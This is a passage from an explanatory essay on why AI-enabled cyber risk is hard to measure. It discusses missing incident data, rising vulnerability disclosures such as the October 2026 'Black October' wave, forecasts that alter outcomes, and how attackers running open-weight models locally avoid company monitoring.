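The same gaps affect forecasts, because forecasters use past incidents to estimate baseline risk. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Without data on failed attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. Attacks on firewalls are especially likely to be missing from the data because they often go undetected.

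A rise in recorded vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that people called "Black October". It included serious flaws in widely used software, and response teams were under strain. This is good evidence that AI has changed security work. But a defender may have found a disclosed flaw before any attacker did, so disclosures could rise sharply in a year when damage falls.

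A forecast can also change the events it predicts. If hospitals replace their firewalls because of a warning and the attacks then fail, the low damage doesn't show that the warning was wrong. To tell whether the warning was wrong or helped prevent damage, researchers could compare hospitals that acted on it with similar ones that didn't, but both groups would need to report their incidents in the same way.

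Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show which ones involved AI. Much of the evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from AI companies, which can look for suspicious activity in their customers' accounts. When attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, no company sees the requests. As these models improve, the companies could report less misuse even while the real amount grows.
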